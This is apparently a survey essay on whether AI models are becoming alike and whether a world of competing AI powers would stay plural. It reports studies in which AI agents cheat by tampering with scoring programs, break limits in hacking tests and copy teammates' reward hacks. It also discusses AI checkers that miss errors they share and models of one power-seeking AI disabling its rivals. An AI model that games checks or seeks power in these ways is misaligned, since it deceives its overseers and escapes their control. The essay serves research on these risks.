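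Distance would still slow imitation. Light takes about four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a group there making two improvements a month would always have about a hundred that its neighbours had not heard of. Across the galaxy, the delay is around 100,000 years and the gap would be about 2.4 million improvements. Isolated civilisations could therefore diverge through invention, even without drift. However, if there were one best design, they might all eventually find it and so become alike without ever having met.

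In an expanding population, being at the edge matters too. In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent marker and put a drop of the mixture on a plate. As the colony spread, its edge separated into single-coloured sectors, because only the few cells at the edge had room to multiply and chance determined whose descendants stayed there. Both colours survived in the colony as a whole, but each stretch of the edge lost one of them.

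A difference in speed makes the result less random. If a faster strain has a sector on a straight front, it spreads outwards as well as forwards and cuts off its neighbours. For every centimetre that the slower strain advances, each edge of the faster sector moves sideways by

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{v_{\text{fast}}}{v_{\text{slow}}}\right)^2 - 1}$$

centimetres. An advantage of only 1% in speed gives about 0.14. A sector one centimetre wide in the middle of a front one metre wide would take over the whole front after an advance of about three and a half metres. In space, agents that valued growth for its own sake would have this kind of edge over settlers who stopped to enjoy what they found.

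The fastest spreaders can be worse at holding the places they reach. In 2013 Dave van Ditmarsch and colleagues repeatedly let *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swarm across plates, and separate populations evolved cells with several tails instead of one. These cells spread faster than their ancestors but competed poorly when forming biofilms, the dense layers in which bacteria settle on a surface. Slower types could therefore replace them later, if newcomers could dislodge the cells that arrived first.

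## Are present-day AI systems becoming alike?

Rival companies build today's leading AI models separately, much as Lenski kept his twelve populations in separate flasks, but they train the models on similar text and test them on similar tasks.

Two ideas shaped the research on how alike AI systems are. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that employers could make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it was more accurate than their separate methods. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models' internal representations of the world converge as the models improve. Researchers have since compared what models write and which questions they get wrong.

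### Answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions with no single right answer to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per question from each. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and scored each pair of answers by how similar their lists were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

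Individual models often gave similar answers when asked the same question 50 times, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

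Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated questions are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They scored pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of same-question pairs in the original data. The models' answers were therefore more alike than the shared question alone would explain, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

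Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and many rarer images appeared too. The effective number of images at order 1 was about 6.2. Much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.9.

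The rarer images show that the models can produce alternatives. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, so their answers might be just as uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small group of paid participants, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

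*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human answers with those of 23 models in 13 languages. In 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language, the model's answers were significantly more alike than people's. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people, except in Basque. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models, so switching models gives a user more variety than asking the same one again.

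These studies show that models are alike, but not whether they are becoming more so. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares older and newer models. It uses passages that people had highlighted on 120 web documents for their own reasons, and measures how far two models, or two readers, picked out the same passages. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 0.203, about five times the score for two readers. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

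Readers highlight for different purposes, which may explain part of the gap between models and people but can't explain why newer models agree more than older ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also fixed their predictions before testing four models released after the main analysis. The new models agreed with the leading existing models at a median of 0.224.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so their mistakes are a better test of similarity. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

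| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,032 multiple-choice questions (Hugging Face) | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| 14,042 multiple-choice questions (Stanford's Helm) | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing more mistakes than random guessing would produce is weak evidence that models are alike. Well-written wrong options mislead people too, so even models with nothing in common would share some mistakes. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Pairs from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more mistakes than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

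Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were independent, their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and both be wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option a third of the times they were both wrong, which adds 3% and brings the expected agreement to 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, then κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer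 different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions accounted for little of the increase.

A second opinion is less useful when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but its answer often lost the vote.

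Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Competent human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable, so monoculture explains only part of the difference.

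The problem extends to AI systems that check other AI systems. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Such a checker is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself.

### Where models still differ

The same models can behave very differently from one another when they work as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest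 rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Two Google models released within a week of each other also behaved differently. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range when it gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, every model tested sometimes tried to break the limits, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. AISI and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that all the models share a weakness but that some developers have reduced it much further than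 others.

Models appear more alike in research on their values. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and inferred their preferences from the choices. More capable models had more similar preferences. But choosing between two descriptions is very different from doing a long task with a chance to cheat, and models with similar stated preferences might still behave differently.

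Whether AI systems are becoming alike therefore depends on the trait, as it did for the microbes. Models might have nearly the same knowledge and blind spots but differ widely in honesty. Greater uniformity would also be welcome in some traits. For example, models would be more useful if every developer reduced its models' cheating rate to 1%.

### Possible causes

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of AI and human legal judgments, suggests several reasons for the similarity, only some of which are forms of selection. Developers mostly use the same kind of architecture, train models on overlapping collections of web text to predict the next piece of text, and refine them with similar methods. Distillation and competition on the same benchmarks may also contribute.

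| Possible cause | Is it selection? |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | No. Separate models learn the same patterns from the same source |
| Similar architectures | Not between models that already share one, though developers may have chosen it because it beat the alternatives |
| Distillation | No. It copies traits between lineages, but developers may select which model to copy |
| Similar preference training | It selects among the answers a model could give, not among models |
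| Competition on benchmarks | Yes, when developers drop low-scoring models and build on high-scoring ones |

The best evidence on when a model's answers become alike comes from models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining). Developers then teach it to follow instructions by showing it examples, and later reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Each model's answers were already very alike after the instruction stage, and the later stages increased the similarity only modestly.

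The researchers then tried to change which images one model favoured. They taught the form of a metaphor to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been through pretraining, using examples on unrelated topics. The model developed favourite images for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of them was in the examples. Adding one example of an image it already favoured made that image more common, and it then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river. It took five to seven copies of an unlikely example to make the model use it.

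Later training therefore seems mainly to reveal and amplify what a model learned in pretraining. This favours a common cause over selection, because no model had to outcompete another for the preference to appear. But Fortier and colleagues studied how much each model repeated itself, so it is an inference that different companies' models share favourites for the same reason. They also found that how often an image appeared in the training text did not by itself predict whether a model would favour it.

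Preference training could still narrow the range of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less well when people rated answers as about equally good. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training on its scores will teach the AI system to give that answer. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small compared with that of what the system has already learned.

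Copying and common ancestry can produce much closer matches. In the Helm data, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Two models are very unlikely to match this closely by learning separately from similar text, so one may derive from the other, or both from a third.

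Copying between companies is harder to rule out in general. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to limit the effect of distillation, but a developer can also train on a rival's outputs, either deliberately or because AI-written text is now common on the web. They also found in a preliminary analysis that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, may not be enough to restore variety.

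Competition on benchmarks is the hardest cause of similarity to assess. Accurate models have been found to be more alike, which selection for accuracy would produce, but the same pattern would appear if the most accurate models had learned more from the same text. Shared mistakes are especially weak evidence for selection, because benchmarks give no credit for wrong answers. Selection could spread a particular mistake only if a model that made it succeeded for other reasons.

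### How to tell selection from a common cause

Price's equation separates the two, given data on how widely people use each model. Suppose two models each have half the market. One makes a certain mistake on 20% of questions and the other on 80%, so the average rate is 50%. A year later the average has fallen to 32%. This could have happened in two ways:

- The models have not changed, but the first now has 80% of the market and the second 20%. The whole fall is in the first term of the equation, which measures selection.
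- Each model still has half the market, but both developers have changed their models so that each makes the mistake on 32% of questions. The whole fall is in the second term, which measures change within lineages.

In the second case both lineages survive, but they have become identical in this respect. Developers might have begun using the same data, copied each other, or each chosen the best of many trial versions. The last is selection inside each company, and the same calculation can detect it if the company keeps the versions it rejected. Selection narrowed the range if the rejected versions varied widely and the released ones did not, but it had little effect if the rejected versions were already alike.

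Selection inside separate companies could also make their models alike without any takeover, as it may have done in the separate Core War runs.

An experiment with a population of agents would need another control. Suppose an experimenter starts with 100 agents that have different instructions, and in each round fills every place with a copy of one of the best performers. Variety will fall, but some of that loss would occur even if the experimenter filled each place with a copy of a randomly chosen agent. With random copying, the probability that two agents descended from different originals would shrink by 1% a round, to about 37% after 100 rounds. Only a loss of variety beyond this would be evidence of selection.

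The agents would also have to work separately, because they can become alike just by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models to test whether they would cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent could see a record of its teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate cheat successfully.

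Cheating spread among the agents by imitation, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Successful cheats also spread, so this imitation could be mistaken for selection. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a market where agents can read each other's work, a trait might become universal without helping any of them to compete.

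### Why users gain when rival AIs differ

Differences between AI systems can protect users even if none of them is fully aligned with the user's interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who takes advice from AIs made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug.

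Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and half the patients do better on each. The right drug gives a benefit of 10 and the wrong one gives 6. Each company values a prescription at the patient's benefit, plus 5 if it is for the company's own drug or minus 5 if it is for its rival's. The doctor tries both companies' AIs and keeps whichever gives better results.

| Advice the doctor follows | Value to the doctor | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker |
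|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe A | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Prescribe the right drug | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the doctor is using an AI that always recommends A, B's maker can win the doctor over by offering honest advice, which raises its own value from 3 to 10, so biased advice can't last. But if A's maker sponsors both AIs, honest advice lowers each sponsor's value from 13 to 10. Neither AI will offer it, and the doctor gains nothing from having two suppliers.

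The general argument works the same way. If the doctor were getting worse advice than an honest AI would give, any company could win the doctor by offering honest advice. If none does, every company must like the current outcome at least as much as the honest one, so the current outcome must also score at least as high on any weighted average of the companies' values. But if some weighted average equals the doctor's values, the doctor must also like the current outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption that the doctor was getting worse advice.

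The match need not be exact. Write $U_i$ for the value that company *i* puts on an outcome, $u$ for the user's, $w_i$ for weights that are not negative and add up to one, and *c* for any constant. The condition is that, for every outcome,

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The user then does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. Suitable weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them. Adding an AI whose biases differ from those of the others can make it possible for a weighted average of the AIs' values to approximate the user's, while adding another copy of an existing AI cannot.

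Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They gave a model 100 differently worded instructions to judge ethical scenarios or rate films, then looked for the weighted combination of these versions that came closest to a target set of judgments. The best combination's error was about 52% lower than the best single version's on the ethical scenarios, and more than 70% lower on the films. A plain average of all the versions did worse than the best single one on films, so the gain depended on which versions were combined and how they were weighted. In simulated markets with up to six AIs, users usually did much better with two AIs than with one.

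The result depends on the strong assumptions that each company commits to a fixed way of answering, that the user can accurately judge which AI gives the best results, and that all users want the same thing. The companies in the model also care only about what the user ends up doing. A real company earns money from each customer it wins, so even two companies with the same bias would have some reason to offer better advice if customers could tell it was better.

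The argument also concerns what AI companies want, while the shared mistakes that Kim and Goel measured concern what models have learned. If both drug companies' AIs had learned the same false claim about drug B, the doctor could switch between them freely, but neither company would know that it could win her over by correcting the claim.

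## Would a world of many competing powers stay that way?

A world of many powers can protect diversity only while there are many powers. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but one power might defeat the rest, or the powers might merge or submit to a common authority.

### Coalitions and the cost of empire

Weaker powers can unite against a leader. Suppose one power has 30% of the world's military strength and seven others have 10% each. The leader is three times as strong as any rival, but together the rivals have 70%. Millidge expects coalition politics when a power is stronger than any single rival but weaker than all of them combined.

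A coalition works only if its members act in time, and each would rather let the others do the fighting. If the leader conquers three rivals one at a time and keeps their strength, it will have 60%, and the remaining four can no longer stop it. The Chinese state of Qin won in roughly this way. Its rivals' alliances broke up, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the last six major states one after another. Napoleon's enemies did better, although it took them six coalitions to force him to abdicate.

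A conqueror also has to govern what it wins. Millidge asks why ancient Egypt never became a world empire, since each conquest should have supplied the resources for the next. He answers that a pharaoh had to send a general, who might want the throne for himself, and appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. As the empire grew, the pharaoh had to trust more of these people.

### Could AI remove the limit on size?

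An AI might not need a general, because it could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Wei Dai argued similarly in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies of one AI, all loyal to a single person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. He had already suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that separate AIs might coordinate by merging their goals.

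Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop the economic side of this. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy efficiently, because much of the knowledge they needed was local and hard to pass on. AI weakens his argument by turning local know-how into data and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it. In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* local managers but can process the affairs of only *K* of them. Joint control multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the fraction of the ordinary return that the manager could earn without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership creates more value whenever

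$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

For a chain of 100 shops with an *α* of 0.2, this condition requires joint control to multiply returns by more than 2.4 if headquarters can process only 50 shops. If it can process all 100, just over 1.2 is enough. Mrs. Fields, a cookie chain, centralised in this way using 1980s software that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

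The model explains why owners might choose larger organisations, but not why rival powers would submit to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, because signals take time to travel, contracts can't cover every event, and competition law may block mergers.

Better communication also makes it easier for small specialists to trade, but this may not keep them independent. In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), Millidge argues that firms and states have mostly grown larger as communication improved, and that a dense enough web of specialists would behave like a single agent anyway. A liver cell, for example, depends on other cells for nearly everything, and the body survives and reproduces as a whole. A merged mind could therefore contain many different parts and still leave no independent powers.

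Distance limits how far merging could go. Millidge estimates that a mind could span one to ten times the distance from the Earth to the Sun if it could wait minutes to hours for its parts to communicate. Such a mind could fill much of a solar system, but light takes years to reach the nearest stars, so several powers might survive in different systems.

Coalitions might also prevent a complete merger, but Millidge has become less confident of this. Rivals can exploit a dominant type only if it has weaknesses, and he doubts that minds with the computing power of a star system would keep any obvious ones. He admits that he may be failing to imagine them, since humans would have been just as unimaginable to the first worms and still have weaknesses.

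Millidge also concedes that nobody would leave a singleton once it had formed, so over time more of the possible futures would end in one. Even if multipolarity had only a 1% chance of ending each century, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 50,000.

A singleton might not be permanent, however. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites Hanson's suggestion that a world government without competitors might decay, as old firms and legal systems seem to. But if singletons had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each century and new ones formed at the same 1% rate, the world would still spend about 91% of its time under one.

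### Could the first powerful AI defeat the rest?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two AIs that seek power. The leader needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later, by a lag *L*, and needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. The result is a single power if

$$A < L + D$$

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind the leader. The rival's defence would be ready after 101 days, so the leader would win by a day. If a shortage of computing power made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the rival would be ready after 126. The shortage helps the rival here because attacking is the slower task and so is delayed by more days. If defence took longer than attack, the leader would win however short the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein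 think this is fairly likely in cyberwarfare, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Heavier investment could favour the defender, who might then find nearly all the flaws.

The leader may still decide not to attack. If an attack failed, it could lose trade or face retaliation, and it may not know whether it is really ahead. It also has to beat every rival to rule alone. If it has an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating them all is about 35%. If all ten run the same software and share one flaw, the chance is 90%. Diversity of design therefore helps to keep power divided. Today's AI models share mistakes, so rival powers might have similar weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also see a drawback to variety, because many different AIs could be harder to align with human interests by the same method.

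The model is better at showing how a multipolar world might begin than whether it would last. It has only one round, assumes that a completed defence always works, and does not allow the AIs to bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that allowing bargaining would make a world of several powers more likely if there is much to gain from trade.

### Conquest, consent and treaties

Assadi asks what could stop competition from taking the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened with farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land and gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, although early farmers were less healthy and worse fed. He considers three possible safeguards: a world government, strong agreements between separate powers, and a defensive advantage so great that a power could ignore its rivals. The probability of an unchosen future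 is then at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no agreements}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. If each is 60%, the result is about 22%. Assadi gives no numbers of his own. His point is that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. An unchosen future might still be diverse, as plankton are.

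A world government could form by consent. International bodies today can mostly offer or withhold benefits such as access to markets, but they might acquire the power to enforce their decisions. A new religion or ideology might also unite countries. In 600 AD, someone wondering who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

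Uneven growth could instead make conquest possible. Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. Those shares imply that Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%, so reaching 95% would require a much larger one. Conquest might be possible with a smaller share than either if only one country could block nuclear missiles.

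Separate powers can sometimes solve common problems without a ruler. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved to the next spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements about power itself are harder to keep. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and so divide disputed land 60 to 40. The stronger state may use its gains to demand more, and nobody can force it to stop.

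Assadi considers technical remedies, such as deposits held by a third party as security, or machines that the rivals build together to enforce a treaty. The machines would have to be trustworthy. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program did so by changing how much of the measurement it analysed.

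### Taxes, subsidies and the rival that does without them

Bostrom argues that if unregulated competition favours agents that give up everything worthwhile, society should change what makes an agent fit. He suggests several instruments:

- a tax on practices such as outsourcing mental functions, set low enough that people still use them where they are most productive
- subsidies for minds that keep consciousness and enjoyment
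- secure property rights, possibly with limits on what some kinds of agent may own
- a ban on the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies

He prefers taxes to a general ban on outsourcing because many agents that care about nothing worthwhile could still do useful work for agents that care about worthwhile things. Policy needs to restrain the former only if they threaten to take over the resources the latter live on.

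Suppose the saver and the spender from the earlier example are equally rich. Without a tax, the saver's wealth grows by 10% a year and the spender's by 9%. A 5% tax on the saver's return, paid to the spender and reinvested, brings both to 9.5%, so each keeps its share.

Suppose a neighbouring country starts out equally rich but has only savers and no such tax. It grows by 10% a year, and after 500 years is almost ten times as rich as the first. Bostrom thinks this selection between groups means that only a singleton, which has no rival to fall behind, could control evolution.

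Bostrom's conclusion is too strong if the smaller country is easy to defend. That country could keep its territory and customs indefinitely, as the Andaman Islanders kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them. The richer country might still take all the unclaimed resources in space. The two countries could also agree on the same tax. Bostrom would count some arrangements between powers as singletons, including a stable alliance of leading powers or a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement. For these, his claim is close to true by definition. A narrow treaty would test the claim better because it would leave taxation, territory and most other matters to each power.

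### Would one shared ban be enough?

Suppose the powers agree on a single rule, a ban on creating agents that value growth alone. The ban does not have to be perfect, as long as the powers find violators while they are still small. Suppose a banned agent starts with 0.1% of all resources, and the powers can defeat it until it has 10%. If it grows by 10% a year and everyone else grows by 9%, the powers have more than 500 years to find it. If it doubles every 10 days and everyone else doubles every 11, the powers have about two years.

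Identifying a violator could be harder than defeating one. An agent that plans to spend its wealth on art in a thousand years would save everything now, as would an agent that values growth. Inspectors would have to work out both agents' intentions or restrict both.

Selection would also continue among the agents the ban allowed. An agent that spent 1% of its return on enjoyment would be legal and would grow by 9.9% a year, so it would gain on one that spent 10%. A rule that everyone must spend at least a tenth of their return on something other than growth would remove this advantage, but officials would then have to decide which spending counted as growth. A rule that avoids intrusive supervision may therefore do little to stop gradual selection.

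Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some restriction of this kind, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Possible restrictions include limits on reproduction, technology and settling space. Supporters of central control tend to imagine their favourite version, and Carlsmith warns that they may instead get totalitarianism, incompetence or something like a guild, whose members keep newcomers out. Learning and experiment might end, and one culture might spread everywhere. He is also unsure that anyone could foresee every new form of competition a controller would have to prevent.

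### Sameness or a plural order

An authority can protect a plural order if its rules only prevent groups from destroying or crowding out one another, without prescribing how everyone must live. Bostrom's subsidies and property rights could serve this purpose, but the inspectors and tax collectors who protect many ways of life could also suppress all but one.

A bad singleton might be unusually hard to remove, partly because it would have no neighbours to correct it. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a global totalitarian state could stay in power by preventing all change, which is easier than judging which changes are safe.

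Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a related reason to prefer several powers. Suppose that each advanced AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI rules, there is a 90% chance that it does not share them. If a hundred AIs share power, about ten of them should be allies, and humans might find a place in a larger coalition, though they might also die in wars between the AIs. As with Forethought's powerholders, a hundred copies of one AI would give no more protection than a single AI.

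Bostrom treats whether anyone should work towards a singleton now as a separate question, since doing so could increase the risk of a permanent oppressive regime. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. If a treaty failed, its members would still have their own governments and could try again, although by then they might face a much stronger rival.
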